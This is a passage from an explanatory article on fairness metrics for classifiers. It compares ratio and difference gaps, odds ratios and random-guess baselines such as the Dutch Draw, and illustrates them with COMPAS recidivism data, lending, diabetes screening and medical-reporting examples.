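where the gap was either the difference gap or the ratio gap. They tried 100 values of λ, from 0.01 to 1, with 100 random starting points for each. The two kinds of model ended up close to the same line. The formula for the ratio gap explains why the penalties are related: a ratio penalty with weight λ is a difference penalty with weight λ/*M*.

Dividing by *M* also makes it possible to lower the ratio penalty without helping anyone. If a model's false positive rates go from 2% and 1% to 12% and 11%, the difference gap stays at 0.01 while the ratio gap falls from 0.5 to 0.08. The error term discourages such increases.

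The last experiment used a Seldonian algorithm, a training method that guarantees with high confidence that the model will stay within a limit the user chooses. The researchers limited either the ratio gap or the difference gap to 0.2, 0.15, 0.1, 0.075, 0.05 and 0.025, and ran the algorithm 1,000 times for each setting. The choice between ratio and difference mattered in this experiment, especially on the COMPAS data. For false negative rates, the models with a limit on the ratio fell on a straight line, while the models with a limit on the difference had a wide range of ratio gaps.

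For false positive rates, the models with a limit on the difference fell nearly on one line, and those with a limit on the ratio fell on two lines below it. Yeh and colleagues take this as confirmation that optimising the ratio reduces the difference. Their formula suggests instead that the algorithm may have met the ratio limit partly by making more mistakes. At the same difference gap, a model with a smaller ratio gap must have a larger *M*, so the models on the lower lines wrongly flagged more people in the group with the higher rate.

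Yeh and colleagues recommend the ratio when the rates are close to 0, and as the safer option when a researcher is unsure, but they would prefer researchers to report both measures. They accept that a law may require the difference, or that a difference may be easier to handle mathematically, and they studied only two groups. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) also prefers the ratio, because a difference does not reflect how large the risk was to begin with. It adds that epidemiologists use the same ratio, which they call "relative risk", and that regulators use ratios too, as in the four-fifths rule. The regulatory argument is limited, since that rule covers only selection rates in US employment.

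### The same example with true negative rates

The case for the ratio depends on which rate is compared. If a tool wrongly flags 2% of the people who would not reoffend in one group and 1% in the other, its true negative rates are 98% and 99%. The ratio of these rates is 0.99, so the ratio gap is 0.01, the same as the difference gap to two decimal places. A designer who constrained true negative rates by ratio would accept the model that Yeh and colleagues warn against.

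Their condition that the rate should be close to 0 avoids this, but only if the designer picks the rate that is close to 0. For that choice, Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, a chapter of the handbook for Cochrane's reviews of medical trials, advise making the less common result the event of interest. Under this rule, a lender that approves 96% of one group and 98% of another would compare rejection rates. The rule is less helpful when both results are common, as with approval rates of 45% and 55%.

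The two-sided ratio of Yang and colleagues covers both a rate and its complement, so there is no need to choose between them. It applies to error rates as well as selection rates. If the groups in the example have equal numbers of non-reoffenders, the overall false positive rate is 1.5%, and the smallest quotient is 1/1.5 = 0.67 whether one starts from the false positive rate or the true negative rate.

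Comparing the groups directly on both their rates and the complements also gives a tighter limit on the difference. Suppose the smaller rate must be at least 0.8 times the larger, and the same must hold for the complements. Then *D* ≤ 0.2*M* and *D* ≤ 0.2(1 − *m*). Adding the two gives 2*D* ≤ 0.2(1 + *D*), so *D* is at most 1/9. Two groups that pass both tests can therefore differ by at most about 11 percentage points, compared with 20 if only one test is applied.

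A ratio near 1 doesn't show how high the rates are. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a model that predicted defaults on loans from the lending platform Lending Club. The ratio was 2.778 before correction, to the disadvantage of low-income borrowers, and 0.973 after. The corrected model reached near-equality by predicting default for about 40% of borrowers in every income quartile. On another data set, the ratio ended within 5% of parity while the difference tripled. A ratio that close to parity limits the difference between the same two groups to about 5 percentage points, but the study measures the difference between the most and least favoured groups, so it can be larger when there are more than two.

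### The case for the difference

The difference converts directly into numbers of people, which is its main advantage. Among the 1,795 Black defendants in Broward County who had no new arrest, COMPAS wrongly flagged 805. At the rate for white defendants, it would have flagged 421, so the difference of 0.214 amounts to 384 people. One cannot convert the ratio of 1.91 into a number of people without also knowing the rates.

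The ratio and the difference can move in opposite directions. In the British tests of police face search, raising the threshold increased the Black-to-white ratio to 138 but cut the difference from 39 to about 5 extra false positives per 100 searches. A police force that wanted to reduce the number of innocent Black people under suspicion would choose the higher threshold, even though its ratio is far worse.

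Higgins and colleagues show that neither a ratio nor a difference can be interpreted without the underlying rates. A ratio of 0.75 could be a fall from 80% to 60%, which is likely to matter, or from 4% to 3%, which may not. A difference of 2 points could be a rise from 58% to 60% or from 1% to 3%. Higgins and colleagues consider differences particularly useful for weighing benefits against harms. A difference is also defined when nobody in either group has the event.

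In *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, Žliobaitė (2015) goes further and advises against ratios altogether because they are hard to interpret and easily misleading. Žliobaitė bases this advice on simulations. Each one gave 10,000 people random scores and, within a chosen share of them, reassigned group membership so that the favoured group had the highest scores. That share served as the true amount of discrimination, and Žliobaitė checked how well each measure recovered it, averaging over 100 runs.

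Ratios overstated the amount of sorting most when positive decisions were rare. Suppose that 10% of people get a positive decision, the protected group makes up 90% of the population, and the simulation sorts a tenth of the people. In the sorted tenth, everyone in the favoured group gets a positive decision and no one in the protected group does. Over the whole population, the selection rates are 19% for the favoured group and 9% for the protected group. Their ratio is 0.47, although nine-tenths of the decisions are random.

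The ratio of 0.47 is misleading if one wants to measure the share of decisions that somebody manipulated, because it overstates that share. But members of the protected group did have less than half the chance of a positive decision, and an applicant would probably care more about that.

Žliobaitė also objects that ratios are lopsided, since they run from 0 to 1 in one direction and from 1 to infinity in the other. Higgins and colleagues describe the standard remedy of taking logarithms. A halving and a doubling should cancel out, but the average of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25, not 1. Their natural logarithms are −0.69 and 0.69, which average 0, the logarithm of 1.

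Žliobaitė recommends the "normalised difference", which is the difference divided by the largest difference possible at the same overall selection rate. For two groups of equal size with approval rates of 96% and 98%, the overall rate is 97%. The widest possible gap at that rate is 6 points, with 94% in one group and 100% in the other, so the normalised difference is 0.02/0.06 = 0.33. Approval rates of 20% and 30% allow a gap of up to 50 points, which gives 0.20. Like the ratio gap, the normalised difference has a divisor that makes small gaps count for more when the event is rare, but its size is the same whether it is computed for approvals or rejections.

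The normalised difference does well in the simulations partly because of how they are constructed. The gap among the sorted people is the largest possible and the gap among the rest is about 0, so the normalised difference comes out close to the share of people the simulation sorted. The normalised difference also depends on the sizes of the groups. If the group with the 98% approval rate makes up nine-tenths of the applicants, the largest possible gap is 22 points and the normalised difference falls from 0.33 to 0.09, although the approval rates are unchanged. Žliobaitė considers the plain difference good enough when groups and outcomes are roughly balanced.

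### The odds ratio

Swapping the two outcomes turns the odds ratio into its reciprocal, because the odds of rejection are 1 divided by the odds of approval. For approval rates of 20% and 30%, the odds are 20/80 = 0.25 and 30/70 = 0.43, and the odds ratio is 0.58. For rejections, the odds are 4 and 2.33, and the odds ratio is 1.71, the reciprocal of the ratio for approvals. The choice of outcome therefore doesn't change the size of the gap measured by the odds ratio. For the false positive rates of 2% and 1%, the odds ratio is 2.02, and for the true negative rates it is 1/2.02.

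The odds ratio is also useful to auditors who cannot obtain every record. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, and the auditor has all the approvals but only half of the rejections. The sample contains 20 approvals and 40 rejections from one group, and 30 approvals and 35 rejections from the other. The ratio of approval rates is 0.72 in the sample and 0.67 in the full data, but the odds ratio is 0.58 in both, because the missing files halve the number of rejections in each group. Gallis and Turner (2019) state in *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* that the odds ratio is the only valid relative measure in traditional medical studies that sample people by outcome in this way.

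The drawback of the odds ratio is that people misread it. It is the approval ratio divided by the rejection ratio, here 0.67/1.14 = 0.58. Those two ratios always lie on opposite sides of 1, so the odds ratio is further from 1 than either of them, and anyone who mistakes it for a ratio of rates will overestimate the gap. In an example from *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios*, 85% of patients on a drug survive and 70% of those on a placebo. The ratio of survival rates is 1.2 and the odds ratio is 2.4. The patients on the drug cannot be 2.4 times as likely to survive, since 2.4 times 70% is 168%.

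Gallis and Turner found such mistakes in published research and in the news. In a trial of a test meant to reduce antibiotic use, 64% of patients in the test group and 78% of the others took antibiotics. That is a relative reduction of 18%, but the odds ratio is 0.50, which could easily be misread as a halving. Their rule of thumb is that the odds ratio is close to the ratio of rates when the event happens to fewer than about 10% of people. Treating the two as the same may therefore do little harm for a fraud model that flags 2% of claimants, but for the Broward false positive rates the odds ratio is 2.65 and the ratio of rates is 1.91.

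In a well-known case, news reports misread odds ratios for race and sex. In a study published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in February 1999, doctors watched videos of actors playing patients with chest pain and decided whether to refer them for cardiac catheterisation, which involves threading a thin tube into the heart. The odds ratio for Black patients was 0.6, and news reports stated that doctors were 40% less likely to refer them. Dartmouth Medical School's *Dartmouth Researchers Urge Caution in Communicating Results to Public* (1999) gives the referral rates as 85% for Black patients and 91% for white patients, so doctors referred Black patients 7% less often. According to Dartmouth Medicine's *Race in cardiac care*, the journal's editors later wrote that they should not have allowed odds ratios in the abstract.

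The three Dartmouth doctors who pointed out the error also found that the gap was limited to Black women, which the merged figures did not show. Doctors in the study referred white men, white women and Black men at the same rate, 90.6%. They referred Black women at 78.8%, and this lower rate came mostly from their decisions about one actress.

The corrected figure of 7% compares the rates at which doctors referred Black and white patients. Doctors declined to refer 15% of Black and 9% of white patients, so the ratio of refusal rates is 1.67. The difference is 6 percentage points for either comparison. The odds ratio combines the two ratios, and a reader could not recover any of the other numbers from it alone.

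Converting an odds ratio into a ratio of rates requires the comparison group's rate *b*:

ratio = odds ratio / (1 − *b* + *b* × odds ratio)

With an odds ratio of 0.583 and *b* = 0.30, this gives 0.583/0.875 = 0.67, as it should. The formula is exact for raw rates, but many published odds ratios come from logistic regressions that adjust for personal characteristics such as age or income, and Gallis and Turner warn that the conversion is then biased. They recommend estimating the ratio directly with a modified Poisson regression, which standard statistical software can fit as easily as a logistic regression.

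## What a random classifier scores

A classifier can have a ratio of 1 without using any evidence. If a court detained defendants by lottery, with the same odds for everyone, the selection-rate ratio and the false positive rate ratio between any two groups would both be 1 on average. Other kinds of guessing produce ratios well away from 1. Knowing which ratios guessing would produce therefore helps in interpreting those of a real classifier.

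A random classifier predicts positive with a fixed probability *t* and ignores everything about the person. A group of *N* people with base rate *p* contains *pN* people with a positive label and (1 − *p*)*N* with a negative one. On average the classifier flags a share *t* of each, so it makes *tpN* true positives and *t*(1 − *p*)*N* false positives. The expected rates follow:

selection rate = *t*

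true positive rate = *tpN* / *pN* = *t*

false positive rate = *t*(1 − *p*)*N* / (1 − *p*)*N* = *t*

positive predictive value = *tpN* / [*tpN* + *t*(1 − *p*)*N*] = *p*

negative predictive value = 1 − *p*

The true and false positive rates are equal because the classifier cannot tell the two kinds of people apart. The positive predictive value does not depend on *t* because the flagged people are a random sample of the group, however many there are. (If *t* is 0, nobody is flagged and the value is undefined.)

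In Garg and colleagues' loan example, the model approved 36 of 60 applicants, of whom 28 would repay and 8 would default. A lottery for the same 36 loans would pick, on average, 24 repayers and 12 defaulters. Its true positive rate would be 24/40 = 0.60, its false positive rate 12/20 = 0.60 and its positive predictive value 24/36 = 0.67, which equals the base rate. A single lottery could deviate from these averages, especially in a small group.

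### The usual choices of *t*

The random classifiers that people use in practice differ only in the value of *t*:

- A fair coin has *t* = 0.5.
- A guesser can use the pooled base rate, which is the share of positive labels among everybody in the data. For the Black and white defendants in Broward County together, it is 0.466.
- A guesser can copy the real classifier's own selection rate, 0.492 for COMPAS. It then flags about as many people as the real classifier, and the two differ only in whom they flag.
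- Always predicting positive (*t* = 1) and never predicting positive (*t* = 0) involve no chance, but they ignore the person just as a coin does.

Most of these are available in standard software. The Python machine learning library scikit-learn includes *sklearn.dummy.DummyClassifier*, which has a "uniform" strategy that predicts each class with equal probability, a "stratified" strategy that predicts classes at random in proportion to their shares of the training data, and a "most_frequent" strategy that always predicts the most common class. The scikit-learn documentation describes it as a simple baseline for judging more complex classifiers.

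The choice of *t* affects some scores and not others. Two of the scores it affects are accuracy and F1, a common summary of the true positive rate and the positive predictive value:

F1 = 2 × PPV × TPR / (PPV + TPR)

A random classifier has an expected accuracy of *tp* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *p*) and an expected F1 of 2*tp*/(*p* + *t*). The table shows the results of these formulas for the 6,150 Black and white defendants in Broward County.

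| | True positive rate | False positive rate | Positive predictive value | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flag | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0.534 | undefined |
| Pooled base rate | 0.466 | 0.466 | 0.466 | 0.502 | 0.466 |
| COMPAS's own selection rate | 0.492 | 0.492 | 0.466 | 0.501 | 0.479 |
| Fair coin | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.466 | 0.500 | 0.482 |
| Always flag | 1 | 1 | 0.466 | 0.466 | 0.636 |
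| COMPAS | 0.654 | 0.352 | 0.619 | 0.651 | 0.636 |

COMPAS is more accurate than every guess. Its F1, however, is 0.6358, and flagging every defendant gives 0.6359.

### Ratios between two groups

If a random classifier selects people with probability *t*(A) in group A and *t*(B) in group B, the ratios of its selection rates, true positive rates and false positive rates are all *t*(A)/*t*(B). The ratio of its positive predictive values is *p*(A)/*p*(B), where *p*(A) and *p*(B) are the groups' base rates.

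A group-blind random classifier selects everyone with the same probability *t*, so *t* cancels and the between-group ratios of selection rates and error rates are all 1. The ratios are therefore the same whether *t* is 0.5, the pooled base rate or COMPAS's own selection rate, although accuracy and F1 differ.

When base rates differ, guessing gives equal error rates but unequal predictive values. A guesser who flags Black and white defendants at the same rate will be correct for 51.4% of the flagged Black defendants and 39.4% of the flagged white defendants, because those are the base rates. The ratio of these positive predictive values is 1.31, and the ratio of negative predictive values is 0.486/0.606 = 0.80.

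The group-base-rate baseline instead flags defendants at random at their own group's base rate, which is 51.4% for Black defendants and 39.4% for white defendants. Since *t*(A)/*t*(B) then equals *p*(A)/*p*(B), the ratios of selection rates, true positive rates, false positive rates and positive predictive values are all 1.31. The ratio of false negative rates is 0.486/0.606 = 0.80.

The next table sets these expected ratios beside the actual ones for COMPAS, which come from Aequitas. White defendants are the comparison group.

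| | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-blind guessing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.31 |
| Group-base-rate guessing | 1.31 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| COMPAS | 1.69 | 1.38 | 1.91 | 1.06 |

The selection rates and false positive rates of COMPAS differ more between the groups than those of either guesser, but its positive predictive values differ less. Among white defendants, 39.4% were arrested again overall, compared with 59.1% of those flagged, a ratio of 1.50. Among Black defendants, the figures were 51.4% and 63.0%, a ratio of 1.22. COMPAS flags were thus more informative about white defendants, which nearly cancelled the effect of the different base rates on positive predictive value.

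COMPAS flagged 72.0% of the Black defendants and 52.3% of the white defendants who had a new arrest, so the ratio of true positive rates is 1.38. Group-base-rate guessing would have flagged 51.4% and 39.4% of them, a ratio of 1.31. The two ratios are close, although COMPAS flagged a larger share of these defendants in both groups.

With Barenstein's corrected counts, every 1.31 in the table would become about 1.43.

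### Perfect sorting and guessing can have the same ratio

A perfect classifier flags everyone with a positive label and nobody else, so its selection rate in each group equals that group's base rate. Its selection-rate ratio is therefore the ratio of base rates, the same as for the group-base-rate baseline.

Suppose that groups A and B have 100 people each, with 60 positive labels in A and 40 in B. Three classifiers each flag 60 people in A and 40 in B:

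| | Correct flags in A | Correct flags in B | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect classifier | 60 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 1.5 |
| Group-base-rate guessing (on average) | 36 of 60 | 16 of 40 | 1.5 |
| Worst possible classifier | 20 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 1.5 |

In A, the worst classifier flags all 40 people with a negative label before anyone with a positive one, and in B it flags only people with a negative label. An auditor who sees only the selection rates cannot distinguish the three classifiers. The ratios of true positive rates and of positive predictive values can distinguish the perfect classifier from the guesser. Both ratios are 1 for the perfect classifier, because both measures equal 1 in each group, and 1.5 for the guesser. The ratio of false positive rates is undefined for the perfect classifier because it makes no false positives.

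### Equal selection rates and equal error rates

The group-blind guesser has the same selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate in every group. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak show in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) that when base rates differ, a classifier can equalize all three only if its true positive rate equals its false positive rate, as a guesser's does. Garg and colleagues described the same conflict in 2020, and the newer paper adds a geometric account and an argument about Dutch audit practice.

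The proof takes two lines. Suppose that the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR) are each the same in both groups. A group's selection rate is, as before, *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR. Subtracting group B's from group A's gives

*s*(A) − *s*(B) = [*p*(A) − *p*(B)] × (TPR − FPR)

The selection rates are equal only if one of the two factors on the right is 0. Either the base rates are equal, or the true positive rate equals the false positive rate, in which case these two rates also equal the selection rate.

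Bargh and colleagues illustrate this with an invented bank that preselects mortgage applications for closer review. It has 6,000 applicants who have been in the housing market for a long time, a third of whom would repay on time, and 2,000 younger applicants, a tenth of whom would. The table shows four ways the bank's classifier might perform, with the experienced group's rate listed first.

| | Selection rates | True positive rates | False positive rates |
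|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.30 and 0.30 |
| B | 0.43 and 0.34 | 0.70 and 0.70 | 0.30 and 0.30 |
| C | 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.70 and 0.70 | 0.10 and 0.26 |
| D | 0.35 and 0.35 | 0.45 and 0.80 | 0.30 and 0.30 |

Only classifier A has equal rates in all three columns, and it does no better than a lottery. Among the applicants it selects, a third of the experienced ones and a tenth of the younger ones would repay, the same as the base rates. Classifier B is useful and has the same error rates in both groups, but its selection-rate ratio is 0.34/0.433 = 0.78, below the four-fifths threshold. Classifier C equalizes selection rates by wrongly preselecting 26% of the younger applicants who would not repay, compared with 10% of the experienced ones.

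A plot with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis shows the same result. Random classifiers lie on the diagonal, where the two rates are equal. If the bank fixes the selection rate at 0.30, each group's possible pairs of rates form a straight line with slope 1 − 1/*p*, which is −2 for the experienced applicants and −9 for the younger ones. Because the slopes differ, the lines cross only once, at (0.30, 0.30), which is on the diagonal.

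The theorem requires predictions that carry no information about the label within either group. A lottery is the simplest way to get them, but a non-random rule can also work. A bank that preselected everybody born on an even day of the month would have equal true and false positive rates, provided that birthdays are unrelated to repayment. Bargh and colleagues therefore go slightly too far in concluding that an organisation that must satisfy all the conditions has to select at random.

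The conflict matters more for better classifiers. When two groups have the same error rates, the gap in their selection rates is the gap in their base rates multiplied by TPR − FPR. COMPAS's overall true and false positive rates were 0.654 and 0.352. With those rates in both groups, it would have flagged 50.7% of Black and 47.0% of white defendants, a ratio of 1.08. A weak classifier can therefore come close to satisfying all the conditions.

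The formula also limits how far unequal base rates alone can move the selection-rate ratio. Put the group with the higher base rate on top. If a classifier beats guessing and has the same error rates in both groups, its ratio lies between 1, which guessing would give, and the ratio of base rates, which perfect sorting would give. COMPAS's ratio of 1.69 is above its base-rate ratio of 1.31, and with the corrected counts its ratio of about 1.8 is still above the base-rate ratio of 1.43. Unequal base rates alone could not have produced this, so the error rates must have differed as well.

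Bargh and colleagues, from the research centre of the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, direct their argument at Dutch audits. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends checking whether a group's share of the people a risk profile selects matches its share of the population. An audit of checks on student grants used the same test. Bargh and colleagues prove that this is the same as requiring equal selection rates, so such an audit can fail a classifier like B and pass one like C. Auditors often have no reliable labels, so they can't calculate error rates. Bargh and colleagues advise them to find out, or at least estimate, whether the base rates differ before interpreting a gap in selection rates.

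### The Dutch Draw

Since the choice of *t* changes a random classifier's expected accuracy and F1, a developer could make a weak model look good by comparing it with a random classifier that scores poorly. *The Dutch Draw* (van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) proposes using the highest expected score of any random classifier as the baseline for each measure.

One version of a random classifier flags a fixed number of people, drawn at random, instead of tossing a coin for each person. The number of true positives then determines the other three cells of the confusion matrix, and for most measures the expected score has a simple formula.

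| Measure | Expected score | Best *t* |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | *t* | 1 |
| True negative rate | 1 − *t* | 0 |
| Positive predictive value | *p* | any above 0 |
| Accuracy | *tp* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *p*) | 1 if *p* > 1/2, 0 if *p* < 1/2 |
| F1 | 2*tp*/(*p* + *t*) | 1 |
| Balanced accuracy (average of the true positive and true negative rates) | 1/2 | any |
| TPR − FPR | 0 | any |

On many of these measures, a random classifier scores best by predicting the same class for everyone. If a share *p* of people are positive and the classifier flags a share *t* at random, its expected accuracy is (1 − *p*) + *t*(2*p* − 1). This is a straight line in *t*, so accuracy is highest when the classifier flags everyone if *p* is above one half, and no one if *p* is below it. F1 gives no credit for true negatives, and its expected value rises until *t* = 1. Measures such as balanced accuracy already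 correct for guessing, so every value of *t* gives the same expected score.

An exception is the geometric mean of the true positive and true negative rates, the square root of their product. It is 0 for a classifier that always predicts one class, because one of the two rates is then 0. In an example from a 2022 preprint by van de Bijl and colleagues, nine of ten cases are positive and the best random guess flags three. There is a 70% chance that the draw misses the single negative case, which gives a score of √(1/3 × 1) ≈ 0.58. Otherwise the score is 0, so the expected score is about 0.40.

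*The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* (2023) proves that the Dutch Draw is the best of all classifiers that ignore people's characteristics, provided that the order of the cases is random. Without that condition, a classifier could do well by flagging the first names on a list that had the positive cases at the top. The result also covers tossing a coin for each person. This amounts to choosing the number of flags by chance and then drawing that many people at random, and an average over different numbers of flags cannot beat the best single number.

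### What it means to lose to a guess

Van de Bijl and colleagues regard a model that scores below the Dutch Draw as a major warning sign. They tested five standard methods on heart disease data in which 58% of the test patients were ill. The Dutch Draw for F1 was 0.735, the score from predicting that every patient is ill. A decision tree scored 0.727 and a method that compares each patient with similar ones scored 0.710, so they advise against using either. Logistic regression scored 0.914.

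The advice goes further than the numbers support. The decision tree had clearly learned something about heart disease. It classified 71% of patients correctly, compared with 58% for the best guess for accuracy, and its true positive rate exceeded its false positive rate by 0.44, while no guess has an expected gap above 0. According to the preprint, a model should beat the baseline on F1 even if its developers trained it for something else, because F1 also describes overall performance. But the baseline here labels every patient ill, and F1 hardly penalises its false positives when most patients are ill. The COMPAS scores also have a lower F1 than flagging everyone, by an even smaller margin, although their accuracy is 12 percentage points higher than that of the best guess.

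Accuracy has the opposite weakness when positives are rare. Van de Bijl and colleagues also took six models that sort photos into 1,000 categories and treated each category as a separate yes-or-no question. With 50 photos per category among 50,000, always answering "no" is right 99.9% of the time. Each model was less accurate than this in some categories, from 43 to 112 depending on the model, and all six were less accurate in 24 categories. Suppose a model recognises 30 of the 50 photos of socks and wrongly labels 40 other photos as socks. It makes 60 mistakes, 20 missed photos and 40 wrong labels, while a rule that never answers "socks" makes 50. The model is less accurate than the rule, although it is about 750 times as likely to answer "socks" for a photo of socks as for any other photo. For the same reason, a model that looks for a few fraud cases among many claimants can be less accurate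 than a rule of never investigating anyone.

Van de Bijl and colleagues accept that no single measure is enough and recommend checking several. They also point out that some measures are useless for comparing a model with a baseline. For example, always predicting positive gives a true positive rate of 1, which no model can beat.

### A baseline for each group

When an analyst compares a classifier with guessing within each group, the choice of guess can also change which group shows the larger improvement. COMPAS's predictions were correct for 63.8% of Black defendants and 67.0% of white defendants. A fair coin would be right half the time in either group, so COMPAS beat it by 13.8 points for Black defendants and 17.0 points for white defendants. The most accurate guess for each group is right 51.4% of the time for Black defendants and 60.6% for white defendants, and COMPAS beat it by 12.4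 and 6.4 points.

Van de Bijl and colleagues suggest rescaling a score so that the best random classifier gets 0 and a perfect classifier gets 1. Rescaled this way, COMPAS's accuracy is 0.26 for Black defendants and 0.16 for white defendants. TPR − FPR, which is 0 for every random classifier, is 0.27 for Black defendants and 0.29 for white defendants, so the groups are nearly equal on that measure.

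Making the most accurate guess from race alone is unsuitable for comparing selection rates between groups, because it flags either everyone in a group or no one. In the uncorrected counts, slightly more than half of the Black defendants and fewer than half of the white defendants had a new arrest, so this method would flag every Black defendant and no white defendant. With the corrected base rates of 0.43 and 0.30, it would flag nobody.

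## Choosing the random classifier to compare with

COMPAS flagged Black defendants 1.69 times as often as white defendants. A random classifier that ignores race has an expected ratio of 1, which leaves the whole disparity unexplained. One that flags each group at its own base rate has an expected ratio of 1.31, which leaves a factor of 1.69/1.31 = 1.29 unexplained. The table divides the other COMPAS ratios in the same way, with white defendants as the comparison group.

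| Ratio of | COMPAS | Relative to group-blind guessing | Relative to group-base-rate guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rates | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.29 |
| True positive rates | 1.38 | 1.38 | 1.05 |
| False positive rates | 1.91 | 1.91 | 1.46 |
| Positive predictive values | 1.06 | 0.815 | 0.815 |

The last row has the same figure twice because both guessers have the same predictive values.

The choice of baseline can determine whether a classifier passes a test. If we adapt the four-fifths rule to a burden, the limit is 1.25. The ratio of 1.69 is far above that limit, but the excess over base rates, 1.29, is only slightly above it. With Barenstein's corrected counts, the excess is about 1.24, just below the limit. Each baseline rests on premises about the labels and about what people are owed, so we can't determine which one is right by arithmetic.

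### The argument for the group-blind baseline

A lottery gives everybody the same chance and uses no information about anyone, so it can favour a group only by luck. A classifier's ratio can differ from the lottery's ratio of 1 by more than luck would produce only if the classifier uses information about people. Anyone who uses that information to burden one group more often should therefore be able to give a reason. On this argument, the decision-maker must explain a ratio other than 1, much as an employer must explain a hiring disparity in a disparate-impact case, but the ratio alone does not prove unfairness.

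Sometimes a gap in selection rates is easy to explain. *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues, 2024) describes admissions at Berkeley, which accepted 44.3% of male and 34.6% of female applicants, a ratio of 0.78. Acceptance rates did not differ significantly within individual programmes. Women had applied more often to programmes with low acceptance rates, so even a separate lottery in each programme would have produced a gap. The paper adds that this does not explain why women had less access to the programmes they wanted.

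The main objection to the group-blind baseline is that an error-free classifier fails it whenever base rates differ. In Broward County, a tool that flagged exactly the people who were arrested again would have a ratio of 1.31, and it could reach 1 only by making mistakes.

*Designing equitable algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) shows how such mistakes could harm patients. Screening for diabetes takes time and money, and earlier research suggests that it is worthwhile for patients whose risk is above 1.5%. Using survey data on 18,000 Americans, the researchers estimated each person's risk from age, body mass index and race or ethnicity. The estimate was above 1.5% for 93% of Asian, 90% of Hispanic, 88% of Black and 76% of white patients. To screen 85% of each group, which is the overall rate, doctors would have to set the risk threshold at about 1% for white patients and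 about 2.5% for Asian patients. Asian patients with a risk of 2% would then miss a worthwhile test, and white patients with a risk of 1.2% would be screened even though the test isn't worthwhile for them.

Defenders of the group-blind baseline can reply that a classifier is perfect only relative to its labels, which may record past discrimination. A tool that predicts arrests without error also predicts the effects of uneven policing on those arrests. This reply is strong for COMPAS but weak for the diabetes example, where the label uses a blood test given to everyone in the survey.

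Even where the reply applies, it does not show that the right ratio is 1, as the defenders need it to, because doubtful labels only make the ratio unknown. Barr and colleagues conclude that when base rates are unequal, measures built on the confusion matrix cannot show whether the data are biased or the groups really differ.

### The argument for the group-base-rate baseline

This argument assumes that the labels are accurate. If the classifier's purpose is to predict them, a group with a higher rate of positive labels should have a proportionally higher selection rate. Equal selection rates, rather than unequal ones, would then need explaining.

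Biswas and Mukherjee (2020), in *Ensuring Fairness under Prior Probability Shifts*, use a criterion of this kind called "proportional equality". It requires the ratio of two groups' base rates to be close to the ratio of their selection rates. The distance between the two ratios is 0 for a perfect classifier and 1.69 − 1.31 = 0.38 for COMPAS.

The philosopher Eva defends a similar criterion for risk scores, called "base rate tracking", which requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. Eva derives it in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* (2024) from the idea that unequal treatment needs a relevant and proportional difference between the people treated. Eva considers the converse, that groups with relevant differences should not be treated alike, about as well supported. If women reoffended much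 less often than men, a tool that predicted similar rates for both would be unfair to women, yet its selection rates would look fair when compared with the group-blind baseline.

Eva leaves open whether to compare by difference or by ratio. Stewart (2024), in *The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness*, shows that the two forms can give different results. Suppose two-thirds of one group and one-third of another have a trait, and a tool gives everyone in the first group a score of 5/6 and everyone in the second a score of 1/2. Each group's average score is 1/6 above its base rate, so the tool passes the difference form. The ratio of the scores is 1.67 and the ratio of the base rates is 2, so it fails the ratio form.

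Stewart prefers the difference form because some bad tools satisfy the ratio form, including one that gives everybody a score of 0. Ratios of selection rates have the same weakness. If two groups have base rates of 60% and 30%, a classifier that flags 4% of the first and 2% of the second matches the baseline's ratio but misses nearly everyone it should flag. Likewise, the excess of 1.29 for COMPAS does not show whether the tool flagged too many people overall.

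The baseline guesses about individuals from their group. It would flag a Black defendant with a probability of 51.4% and a white defendant with the same record with a probability of 39.4%, which is plainly racial discrimination. Such guessing is acceptable for calculating each group's expected totals, since nobody proposes to use it in court and a perfect classifier reaches the same totals without using race. But because a classifier can match the baseline either by judging people on their race or by judging them accurately, a match is weak evidence of fair treatment.

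The baseline also conflicts with equal error rates. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, proved that a tool cannot satisfy both outside trivial cases. For a yes-or-no classifier this follows from the formula for the selection-rate gap under equal error rates, which multiplies the base-rate gap by TPR − FPR. The two gaps match only if TPR − FPR is 1, which means no errors at all. For a classifier as weak as COMPAS, equal error rates would give a gap of less than 4 percentage points, while the group-base-rate baseline expects 12. So the weaker the classifier, the more inequality this baseline excuses. (Stewart extends the theorem to the ratio form, but a classifier without false positives is an exception. If it finds 60% of the positives in each group and flags nobody else, its error rates are equal and its selection-rate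 ratio is the ratio of base rates.)

### Base rates that move

The group-base-rate baseline depends on the base rates, which can change from year to year. Biswas and Mukherjee found that among people in the COMPAS data whom the county screened in 2013, 48.6% of Black and 32.7% of white defendants reoffended, a ratio of 1.49. For 2014 the shares were 70.6% and 63.6%, a ratio of 1.11. Dividing the overall flagging ratio of 1.69 by the 2013 ratio gives an excess of 1.14, while dividing it by the 2014 ratio gives 1.52.

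Much of the change, which Biswas and Mukherjee present as an example of a real shift, is probably an artefact. The mistake that Barenstein found affects only people screened after 1 April 2014, so it inflates the 2014 base rates of both groups and pulls their ratio towards 1. Errors like this one affect any baseline that depends on the labels.

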